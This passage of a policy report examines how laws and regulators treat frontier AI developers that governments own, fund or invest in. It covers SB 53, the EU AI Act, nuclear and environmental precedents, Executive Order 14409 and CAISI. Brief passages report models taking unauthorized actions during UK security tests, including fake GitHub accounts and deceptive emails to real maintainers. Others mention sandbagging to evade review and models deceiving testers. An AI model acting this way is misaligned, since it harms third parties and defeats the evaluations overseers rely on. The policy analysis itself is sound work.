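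None of this was close to becoming law. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that, as of mid-September, none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune have negotiated with Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the bill would also let the government block some releases and would override state laws. The senators had not published the text, so outsiders could not check whether it covered government developers. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had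 stalled by late September and that Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

House and Senate Democrats published further plans in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. One plan would make it easier for injured people to sue developers.

### Rules in Europe, South Korea and China

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines the "provider" of a model as any person, company or other body, including a public authority or agency, that develops the model and places it on the market. The Act also covers providers outside the EU if they sell there, so a foreign government ministry that sold a general-purpose model in France would have the same basic duties as OpenAI.

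Those duties include keeping technical documentation, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which many leading developers have signed, sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

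The EU AI Act's main exemptions depend on what an AI system is for. Article 2(3) excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of organization sells or uses them. A private defence company therefore gets the same exemption as an army. The word "exclusively" greatly narrows this exemption, because a provider that sells one system to both soldiers and hospitals must comply with the Act.

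A developer that supplied a general-purpose model only to a defence ministry would probably be exempt, since Article 2(3) protects member states' powers over national security as well as excluding military AI. The wording is open to dispute, however, because the military exclusion refers to AI "systems", meaning finished products, while the duties for frontier developers apply to the underlying models.

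The Act also excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research, and it generally does not apply to research before a model goes on the market. A public laboratory could therefore train a very powerful model and use it only for research without triggering the Act. Releasing the model to the public for free might trigger it, but only if the release counted as commercial activity, and courts have not settled when a public laboratory's release does.

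The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In late 2025, the Commission proposed to delay the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, but did not propose changing the dates for general-purpose models.

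Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far its own authorities can fine public bodies. The Commission's power to fine model providers has no exception for public bodies, so it could apparently fine a public developer. A government laboratory with no turnover would still face a fine of up to €15 million.

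The 2024 AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, takes nearly the opposite approach to New York's. Governments that ratify it must apply its principles to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf, but they have more choice about how to meet their obligations for other private companies. The convention therefore covers public developers more clearly than private ones.

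The convention's exceptions remove much of this advantage for frontier AI. It doesn't cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international human rights law. It binds governments and places no direct duties on developers. The United States signed the convention in 2024, but signing alone does not bind a country to carry it out.

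South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its definition of an AI business includes state bodies as well as companies, and it can apply to foreign developers whose work affects Korean users. Developers of systems that meet a computing threshold of 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. AI used only for defence or national security is exempt. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so reputational damage would be a greater concern for a state-owned developer.

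China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI apply to anyone who offers such services to the public in mainland China, including state-owned companies. State-controlled China Mobile, for example, registered its Jiutian model with regulators. The rules do not cover companies and research institutes that use their models only internally, so a military laboratory with no public service would be exempt. The rules also focus more on political content, personal data and discrimination than on loss of control or biological weapons, so they require little of what SB 53 requires.

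### One model, four developers

In four hypothetical cases, a developer trains the same model using more than 10^26 operations. In the first, the developer is a private company with $2 billion in annual revenue that sells the model to the public. In the second, the same company trains the model for the US government under a contract that keeps the project secret. In the third, the developer is a national laboratory in California that the Energy Department owns and a private contractor runs. In the fourth, it is a foreign state-owned company that has more than $500 million in revenue and sells the model in California and the EU.

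The table gives the most likely answer for each duty in SB 53, with the nearest EU equivalent in the final column.

| Duty | Private company | Same company, classified contract | US national laboratory | Foreign state-owned company, in California | Same foreign company, in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Yes | Yes, with redactions | Probably not | Yes | Must manage serious risks, but need not publish a full framework |
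| Transparency report | Yes | **Unsettled:** the contract may override it | Probably not | Yes | Technical documents for regulators and a public summary of training data |
| 15-day incident report | Yes | **Unsettled:** secrecy law may block the details | Probably not | Yes | Yes, "without undue delay" |
| Internal-use summary | Yes | **Unsettled:** the contract may override it | Probably not | **Unsettled** for use outside the US | No direct equivalent |
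| Whistleblower protection | Yes | **Unsettled** for classified information | **Unsettled** for the contractor's staff | Yes for staff in California; **unsettled** abroad | Yes for workers in the EU |

All of the duties apply to the private company. If the FRONTIER Act became law, the company might also fall into the bill's top tier, because the bill counts revenue over three years. At $2 billion a year, its revenue would total $6 billion, which would be enough if it had also spent $10 billion on AI.

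Under the classified contract, the company keeps its $2 billion in revenue, so it is still a large developer. Its framework has to apply to all its frontier models, including the secret one, but the company can describe general methods without revealing that the secret model exists. The transparency report is harder to square with secrecy, because SB 53 requires one when a developer makes a model available to a third party, and a federal customer is a third party. If the model's existence is secret, the company will probably rely on section 5(d) to publish nothing.

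An incident would put the company in a worse position. It might be able to send California an unclassified account that doesn't name the project, saying, for example, that a model escaped control and injured someone. If even that account revealed a secret, federal law would override SB 53. Employees could take their concerns to a federal authority with the right clearance, but SB 53 would not protect an employee concerned only about a lawful federal use of the model, because its whistleblower provisions contain the same exclusion.

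SB 53's wording seems to cover the laboratory's contractor, since it is a private company. If a large university owned the contractor, as the University of Chicago owns Argonne's, the university's revenue would count too. But the contractor would be performing a federal function at a federal facility, so *Goodyear Atomic* would probably block the state's rules. It is even clearer that California could not make federal employees comply if they trained the model themselves.

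Whistleblowers' protection under state law could depend on where the laboratory is. Some federal sites are "enclaves", land over which a state has given up most of its authority, and state laws passed afterward often don't apply there. In 2000 a California appeals court rejected state retaliation claims by a Lockheed Martin employee who had worked at Vandenberg Air Force Base, an enclave. Employees at a laboratory outside an enclave would have a better chance with such claims, though they would probably be safer relying on federal whistleblower law.

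Another gap arises if the laboratory lets a company sell its model. SB 53 binds whoever trained the model, so a company that sold it without training it further would not be a frontier developer. The laboratory would probably be immune, so possibly nobody would owe California a transparency report. The EU's definition of a provider covers this case better, since it can include an organization that has someone else develop a model and markets it under its own name.

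California's law probably applies to a foreign state-owned company much as it does to a private one, because selling software is ordinary commerce. US law gives foreign governments and the companies they own some immunity from lawsuits, but makes an exception for commercial activity. The state's Attorney General could therefore probably seek a penalty if the company failed to publish a transparency report. Collecting the penalty might take much longer if the company has few American assets.

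It is less certain that these laws cover what happens at the company's headquarters. SB 53 has no express geographical limit, and Morrison Foerster thinks it may apply outside California. But a court might hesitate to demand summaries of how a foreign government's company uses its model in its home country, or to protect an engineer who works there. In New York, the company could also argue that the RAISE Act doesn't apply to it at all because it is a governmental entity.

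In Europe that argument would fail, because the AI Act explicitly covers public bodies. The company would have to appoint a representative in the EU, and the Commission could ask for its technical documents and, if necessary, restrict the model's sale. If the company supplied the model only to European defence ministries, most of these duties would probably no longer apply, even though the model and its owner had not changed.

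## How governments enforce rules against bodies they own or fund

Regulators have no track record of enforcing safety laws against state-owned frontier developers. The best evidence on enforcement comes from older industries, such as electricity, water and nuclear energy, where publicly and privately owned organizations have long done similar work.

### Air pollution and drinking water

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private facilities under two American environmental laws. For the Clean Air Act, it used federal records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals. Governments owned about 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, it used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people, 89% of which were government-owned.

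They chose these industries because public and private hospitals do much the same work, whereas a town incinerator and a corporate aluminium smelter have little in common. They then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how much one factor matters while holding others constant. The factors they held constant included recent violations, facility size, and poverty and unemployment in the surrounding county, as well as differences between states and between years.

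| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air rules in a given year | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious or persistent air violations | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | About 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | About 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment for an air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
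| A fine for an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action for a water violation | About 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The gaps are smaller in absolute terms than these percentages suggest. In a typical year, about 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke the air rules, and public ownership raised the chance by only about one percentage point. For water, the gap in health violations was one extra violation a year for every 50 utilities. The difference in fines was larger, at about five percentage points.

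Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to politics. A private utility can often pass the cost of new equipment to its customers, but the manager of a city waterworks has to persuade elected officials to raise rates. A public body also loses less by breaking the rules, since it has no share price and few competitors, and legislators may protect it. After the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned electricity company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, Congress exempted the dam from the law.

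Regulators have their own reasons to be lenient with public bodies. Fining a city's waterworks takes money from the people the regulator is trying to protect, and closing it is rarely realistic. As Konisky and Teodoro point out, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could hardly threaten to shut down the Navy. Regulators may also see a public body's managers as colleagues, or expect politicians to overturn a penalty.

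The data fit this explanation but do not prove it. Many private American hospitals are nonprofits, for example, so the comparison does not fully separate profit-seeking firms from other organizations. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air analysis to every kind of facility in the federal records, the gap in violations was no longer statistically significant. An earlier study of water systems concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro think its detailed results broadly agree with their own. The true gap could also be larger than the recorded one, because regulators who are lenient with public bodies may record fewer of those bodies' violations.

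*Regulating Government*, by Davies and Probst, also found that public bodies were more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Water Act. Public facilities made up two-thirds of the major facilities in significant breach, partly because towns run most large sewage works. Davies and Probst warned that poor data made a full comparison difficult.

The finding about testing and reporting applies best to AI, because public utilities did worst on these procedural duties and frontier AI laws consist mostly of similar ones. The explanation about money applies less well. A government that wanted its own frontier model would probably fund it generously, so the laboratory would not lack money for safety reports.

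The study is also weak evidence about how a large federal project would be treated. Its sample included only 15 federal power plants, 49 federal hospitals and 73 federal water utilities, and the results on punishment were mixed when Konisky and Teodoro separated the levels of government. Few presidents care whether a particular veterans' hospital is fined over its boilers, but a president would care a great deal about a national AI laboratory, so political protection for it might be much stronger than these averages imply.

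### The Atomic Energy Commission and the 1974 split

The US federal government has owned nuclear facilities both with and without a separate regulator, which allows a comparison that the pollution study does not.

From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power while also running the plants that made nuclear weapons. Critics doubted that it could judge reactors strictly while encouraging utilities to build them. At hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own engineers said its proposed rules for emergency cooling systems were too weak.

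Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It gave the regulation of civilian nuclear power to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and weapons work to a separate agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977. Separating regulation from research and weapons work did not by itself make reactors safe. In 1979 a privately owned reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down while under NRC supervision.

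The split also left most weapons plants and government laboratories outside the NRC's authority. The Energy Department kept checking them itself, as its predecessors had since 1946, according to *DOE's Nuclear Safety Enforcement Program Should Be Strengthened* (1999), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO's *External Regulation Savings in Safety and Health Activities at DOE Science Laboratories* (2003) called this arrangement unusual, because nearly all other federal facilities had to meet the NRC's standards for nuclear safety and the Labor Department's standards for worker safety.

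### Self-regulation at the Energy Department

During the Cold War, the government shielded weapons production from independent oversight to make as many weapons as possible. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) says this seriously harmed workers, nearby communities and the environment. The association campaigns on nuclear weapons, but the government's own agents found some of the evidence. In 1989 the FBI and the EPA raided Rocky Flats, a federally owned plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs. Rockwell, the company that ran it, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million.

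Congress had begun to tighten oversight the year before the raid. It created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent body that investigates weapons sites and recommends improvements but cannot order them. It also let the Energy Department fine the contractors that run its sites, but the same law excused seven laboratory contractors, most of them nonprofit, from paying. One was the University of Chicago, which ran Argonne National Laboratory. The department later extended the exemption to all nonprofit educational institutions.

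Congress exempted these contractors because they then received only their costs and had no profit from which to pay a fine. It feared that universities would stop running laboratories rather than risk their own money. By 1999 nearly all of the contractors could earn a fee on top of their costs, and GAO argued that they could pay penalties from that fee.

The department took eight years to start fining anyone. It had proposed enforceable rules in 11 areas of safety but had finished only two by 1999. Between 1996 and 1998 it assessed $1.8 million in penalties, but about $605,000 of that, or a third, was assessed against contractors that were exempt from paying.

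Safety violations could cost the University of California little under its contract to run Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. In the 1998 financial year, the university had serious nuclear safety problems there, and the Department of Energy assessed $313,125 in penalties, which the university did not have to pay. It still received 96% of its $6.4 million fee. Under the following year's contract, poor performance on safety and health could reduce the fee by at most $252,000, while the university would receive about $1.1 billion to run the laboratory.

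The department rated another contractor's safety work at Brookhaven National Laboratory as good or excellent even though radioactive tritium had been leaking there into an aquifer that supplied drinking water. The department eventually ended that contract, a much heavier penalty than any fine. A government can always end a contract with a contractor it hires, but this is a slow and disruptive way to deal with ordinary violations.

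GAO saw some merit in self-regulation. It found that the department's enforcement office, which had only four investigators, was fairly objective because it was separate from the offices that managed the laboratories, and that publishing the penalties drew attention to safety. Congress ended the exemption in 2005, as GAO had recommended, although a nonprofit's penalties in any year still cannot exceed its fee.

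#### The advisory board since 2025

The safety board's recent loss of members shows how much an adviser depends on the body it advises. By law, the board has five members appointed by the president. It lost its quorum in January 2025 and had one member left by October, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). A president can weaken the board by leaving seats empty, without abolishing it or changing its powers.

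The Atomic Energy Act requires the Energy Secretary to give the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the board considers necessary. In March 2026, senior Energy Department officials issued a memo asserting that the Secretary could refuse access by deciding that a matter lay outside the board's jurisdiction. In an April letter to the Secretary, the board replied that the law leaves that judgment to the board (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026). It added that some officials had blamed their silence on its lack of a quorum, which is not a valid reason under the law.

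In July the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board told Congress that its problems with access were the worst in its history. The department had explicitly refused eight requests in six months. It had also stopped supporting a review of electrical testers at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons, so the board could not complete the review. A fault in such a tester could send stray current into a weapon.

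Some of the department's objections are reasonable. Some of the material concerned buildings where no nuclear work takes place, and officials may want to discuss early plans in private. But the department decided what to black out, so the board could not check whether the hidden passages fell outside its remit. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported in November that the board still lacked full access to the government's nuclear site in Nevada.

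The dispute arose while the department was trying to increase weapons production and revise its safety rules. Weapons work was also urgent during the Cold War, so oversight of these sites has been weakest when the owner most wanted output. A government racing to build advanced AI would face similar pressure.

The closest AI parallel would be a frontier model trained at an Energy Department laboratory. The department would be the owner, the customer and, under its usual approach, the safety inspector. The safety board covers defence nuclear facilities and has no authority over AI models, so the project would start without even its advice. Inspection would also be harder than at a nuclear facility, because a radiation dose is much easier to measure than a model's tendency to deceive its testers.

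### Public owners with separate regulators

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned company, has seven nuclear reactors, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses under much the same rules as private ones. In 1985 TVA shut down all five reactors it then had in operation because of safety and management problems. It could not restart them until the NRC was satisfied. The first returned to service in 1988 and the last in 2007. The NRC thus helped keep TVA's most valuable equipment idle for years, at great cost to the company and its customers.

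The NRC also fines TVA. In November 2020 it proposed a penalty of about $900,000 over how staff started up a reactor at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee in 2015 and the inaccurate information they gave afterwards. TVA pays such fines mainly from electricity sales, so a penalty is more than a transfer of tax money between government accounts.

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California is closer to a research laboratory that might train AI. NASA owns it, but the university that runs it under contract holds licences from outside safety regulators. According to GAO, the Energy Department considered the laboratory's safety similar to that of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the department regulated itself. After the department adjusted the figures to make them comparable, NASA's laboratory had about 28% fewer safety staff, but it also handled much less radioactive material. The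 comparison suggests that outside regulation can work at a government laboratory without a large bureaucracy, but it does not show that outside regulation makes a laboratory safer.

The Energy Department nevertheless rejected outside regulation of its science laboratories, saying the costs would exceed the benefits. GAO estimated that outside regulation could save the department up to $41 million a year or cost it up to $5 million a year, depending on how much of its own oversight it kept. The outside regulators would have needed another $6.9 million a year. These sums are small compared with the ten laboratories' combined budget of over $4 billion, so the department may have cared as much about keeping control as about money.

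TVA and the weapons plants are both imperfect guides to the effect of a separate regulator. TVA runs commercial reactors of the same general type as private utilities do, whereas the weapons plants were older, dirtier and secret, and would have been more dangerous under any regulator. But TVA's history does show that a federal regulator can demand changes from a federally owned body, provided that it can withhold a licence, which no American regulator can do to an AI developer.

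The NRC's independence is also weaker than it was when TVA's reactors sat idle. President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can probably dismiss the others without giving a reason. A president who wanted a federal reactor running could therefore pressure both its owner and its regulator.

### Why federal agencies rarely sue each other

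In 1989 the Air Force asked the Justice Department whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could fine it. The department's Office of Legal Counsel answered in *Constitutionality of Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Imposition of Civil Penalties* that the commission could, as long as the president had a chance to step in. But if the Air Force refused to pay, the executive branch would have to settle the matter internally rather than in court.

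The US Constitution lets federal courts decide only genuine disputes between opposing parties, and two agencies that answer to the same president may not count as opponents. In 1997 the Office of Legal Counsel repeated its long-standing view that lawsuits between federal agencies are "not generally justiciable", meaning courts usually cannot hear them. It also considered such lawsuits a threat to the president's power to supervise the executive branch.

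For years, the EPA struggled to enforce pollution rules against other federal agencies. The Congressional Research Service (1990) described it as "largely confined to jawboning" (persuasion) at federal sites. The EPA could hope that states or private citizens would sue to enforce its agreements with other agencies, and it could act directly against the private companies that ran some of the sites. The second option mattered at Rocky Flats, where prosecutors could charge Rockwell, the company that ran the site, but not the Energy Department.

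Congress has since made fines easier to impose. The Reagan administration had argued that one part of the executive branch could not issue orders to another. Congress rejected this in a 1992 hazardous waste law that gave the EPA clear authority over federal facilities. In a 2000 opinion, reproduced by Louisiana State University's Medical and Public Health Law Site, the Justice Department concluded that the law plainly allowed penalties against federal agencies. The EPA still has to rely on the rest of the executive branch if an agency will not pay.

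The EPA and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, spent 12 years in a dispute over pollution from TVA's coal plants. In 1999 the EPA ordered TVA to install pollution controls at plants that, it said, TVA had rebuilt without the right permits. TVA refused, and in 2003 a federal appeals court held that TVA could ignore the order until the EPA proved the violation in court. The dispute ended in 2011, after North Carolina and environmental groups had also sued. TVA agreed to spend $3 billion to $5 billion on pollution controls and to pay $10 million in penalties. The EPA signed a compliance agreement, while four states and three environmental groups obtained a settlement that a judge could enforce.

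Such outsiders would have less power to enforce rules against a federal AI laboratory. States would probably run into federal immunity, and only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, so AI safety groups could not sue in the state's place. If Congress wanted enforcement that a president could not stop, it could let states and private citizens sue, as it has in several pollution laws.

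### The government as a shareholder

A government shareholding creates a different problem. The developer stays private and the ordinary regulators keep their authority over it, but they may be slower to use that authority. Nat Purser, of the consumer group Public Knowledge, warned in NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* against a situation in which "the government becomes less willing to impose, or enforce, safety rules" because the rules could reduce the value of its investment.

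This conflict of interest might involve billions of dollars. If investors value a developer at $1 trillion, a government's 5% stake is worth $50 billion. If officials then delay a new model for safety reasons and the developer's value falls by 10%, the government loses $5 billion on paper.

The federal government's $5 billion loss in this example is 5,000 times SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. The comparison is a little misleading, however, because California would collect the fine, so no single official would weigh one against the other. It is more relevant to the private shareholders, who would lose $95 billion. A $1 million fine would hardly persuade them to accept a delay, whether or not the government owned the other 5%.

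The government spends about $7 trillion a year, so its $5 billion loss equals a little over six hours of spending. The loss might also be temporary, because a developer could recover much of its value by releasing a safer model a few months later.

Through tax, the government already has a larger financial interest in these companies than a 5% shareholding would give it. The federal tax on corporate profits is 21%. If a developer worth $1 trillion paid that rate on all its future profits, the government's share would be worth about $266 billion, more than five times the value of the shareholding. Companies usually pay less than the full rate. Still, the government loses money when a profitable company slows down, and it regulates banks, drug makers and airlines anyway.

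The shares could still add political pressure because newspapers would report their value every day, while future tax revenue has no daily price. Axios notes that a financial interest in AI companies' growth would suit President Trump's existing preference for light regulation. The shares would then reinforce a policy he already had.

A government can have a conflict of interest before it owns any shares in a company, if it is negotiating for shares while judging the company's product. Axios reported in July 2026 that officials were still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely while the company was discussing a stake with them.

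#### When a shareholder would accept too much risk

A shareholder has some reason to care about safety, since a catastrophe could destroy the company, but this reason covers only the company's own losses. In the example, delay costs the government $5 billion for certain. Suppose that releasing the model immediately risks an accident that would make the government's $50 billion stake worthless, and that the delay would remove this risk. An official who cared only about the shares would release the model unless the chance of an accident was above 10%, because only then would the expected loss exceed $5 billion.

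A regulator that counted the deaths an accident might cause would stop a release at a far lower risk than one that counted only the government's possible loss on its shares. This difference matters more for AI than for most industries in which governments hold shares, because the worst accidents could do much more damage than the developer is worth.

The incentive also depends on how many developers the government partly owns. If it held 5% of one company, it would lose money when a delay sent that company's customers to a rival. If it held 5% of every leading developer, as OpenAI has proposed, its shares in the rivals might gain much of what it lost on the delayed company. Officials could then be strict with one careless developer at less cost to the government. A rule that slowed the whole industry would cost the government more, since it would reduce the value of all its shares.

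#### The General Motors case

The US government has previously regulated the safety of a company it partly owned. It took about 61% of General Motors in 2009 to save the carmaker, and held shares until December 2013. During that time, some of the company's cars had a faulty ignition switch that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. The company eventually linked the fault to 124 deaths. Federal safety regulators reviewed the airbag failures in 2010 but decided not to open a formal investigation. General Motors began its recall in February 2014, two months after the government sold its last shares, and in May the regulators fined it $35 million, the most the law then allowed.

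Government ownership was probably not the main reason the regulator declined to investigate General Motors, although the timing looks suspicious. The regulator had also declined in 2007, when the government owned no shares, and the company had hidden what it knew. A lack of information explains both decisions better than a wish to protect the investment. The government also planned from the start to sell its shares, so the case is a weaker guide to a fund that might hold AI shares indefinitely.

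## What outside evaluators can see

Federal regulators missed the ignition fault in General Motors cars largely because the company hid what it knew. Regulators face the same problem with frontier AI because most of the evidence about a dangerous model is on its developer's computers. State ownership or sponsorship can give officials more access than a company would normally give an outsider. It can also bring secrecy rules that reduce what the public learns about a model, even as officials learn more.

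### How Executive Order 14409 works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, which helps defend civilian government networks, 60 days to build a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities in AI models, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, had only a consulting role. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

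The NSA director then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. The order's wording leaves some doubt about whether the director only applies the threshold or also sets it. Either way, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body.

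The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days. Under the order, this period is counted back from the date when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", not from public release, as news reports often say. The government may therefore see a model well over a month before the public does. The government also helps choose the partners, who are supposed to use their early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days.

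None of this is compulsory for developers. The order rules out requiring a licence or permit to release a model, and it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A developer that disagrees with the NSA director has no appeal under the order. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears, of the software security company Black Duck, who calls voluntary review "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress".

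In practice, officials have other ways to apply pressure. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* lists procurement, research funding, classified work and export controls. The Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 within weeks of the order, so a developer that declined an invitation to cooperate would have had some reason to worry.

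### The unpublished framework

The order also required officials to write a framework for how developers would take part. They finished it by the deadline at the start of August, and the White House went through it with companies on 4 August. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft. Campus Technology, citing Politico, reports that they asked to keep running A/B tests (comparisons of product versions) without government interference, and that the White House agreed.

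People who were not at the briefing know the framework's contents only from leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models, whose weights the public cannot download, if they are state of the art and pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that neither "state of the art" nor "national security risks" had a clear definition. Under the framework, companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies will review them.

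During the review, the model would reportedly be kept in a high-security environment that logged every use, and the company's employees would have limited access to it. If the leak is accurate, this is stricter than anything in California's or New York's laws, which let a developer use an unreleased model internally as long as it manages and reports the risks. Leaving out models with downloadable weights is harder to defend, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release many of the strongest ones, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

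The government has a good argument for classifying the tests themselves. Detailed tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks could help criminals or foreign spies choose a model and improve it. A developer that knew the exact questions could also train a model to underperform on them and so avoid the review.

These arguments do not justify hiding the whole framework, which the order never classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* quotes a White House official's answer to this point, which was about unclassified material in general: "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* adds that nothing in the order requires publication. So the administration can legally keep the framework private, but it has not publicly explained what harm publication would do.

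The objections come from people who seldom agree. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in a post that Forlini quotes that the country cannot rely on "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer, who opposes most AI regulation, called the arrangement a de facto licensing regime. Representative Lori Trahan, who wants more regulation than Thierer does, said that oversight belongs in a civilian agency where people can question it.

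On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked the president to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that officials might have to withhold parts of it for security, but wanted to see its standards, requirements and structure. They also argued that rules known only to the largest companies could help those companies capture their regulator. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares the problem with banking, where outside auditors have to know what counts as a violation.

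Five Democratic senators had made a more practical request in August, asking for an unclassified explanation, with a classified annex if necessary, of which agencies decide, whether independent experts take part and how a developer can appeal. Governments often split documents this way. Publishing the procedure while keeping the test questions secret would meet most of the critics' objections with little harm to security.

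The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. The main changes reported since then concern who supervises the testing. In October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to Gizmodo, Cairncross was one of the officials who told CAISI in June to stop publishing its reports on models.

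### What CAISI can test, publish and compel

Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in June 2026 the White House was pressing Meta to join the five developers that already had testing agreements with CAISI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were not yet public.

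CAISI's main advantage over a private evaluator is access to classified information. Its agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. To check whether a model's advice on building a warhead is accurate, a tester needs to know the right answer, and US law keeps much of that answer secret, so a private auditor without security clearances couldn't do the job. Since 2024, Anthropic has let the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American arsenal, test its models in a classified setting.

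CAISI's access to models without their usual safeguards is less of an advantage, because a company can give a private evaluator the same access. NIST's description of the agreements also does not mention a right to interview staff or see internal records, which a full external audit would include.

In June, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the executive order. The Journal linked the instruction to fears that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In a letter dated 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, because its findings helped researchers and exposed security flaws in Chinese models.

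ABC News slightly overstated the case when it reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. NIST lists assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, released in June and August, followed by guidance on handling incidents during training and a draft on measuring how much a model helps its users. CAISI has thus kept informing the public about weaknesses in a foreign competitor's models, but Americans have had to look elsewhere, often to Britain, to learn how their own country's models performed.

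The UK's AI Security Institute has published findings that were embarrassing for both the developers and itself. Nolan reports that during the institute's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. The models created fake accounts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and sent deceptive emails to maintainers of real software. The institute had deliberately connected the models to the internet and switched off some safeguards, so its test design was partly to blame.

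Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the companies' published documents for these models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some that were kept secret, and the British institute has more than three times as many staff. But the British institute has no authority over either developer, and its government owns neither, so a state body evidently doesn't need ownership or authority to inspect private models closely and publish what it finds.

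CAISI cannot require a company to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault, and other federal officials can ignore its advice. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the restriction in June, but its results had little apparent influence on the decision, and senior White House and Treasury officials had more.

CAISI has little protection from the administration. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That would make the centre harder to abolish, but developers could still refuse its tests.

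### What METR saw at Anthropic

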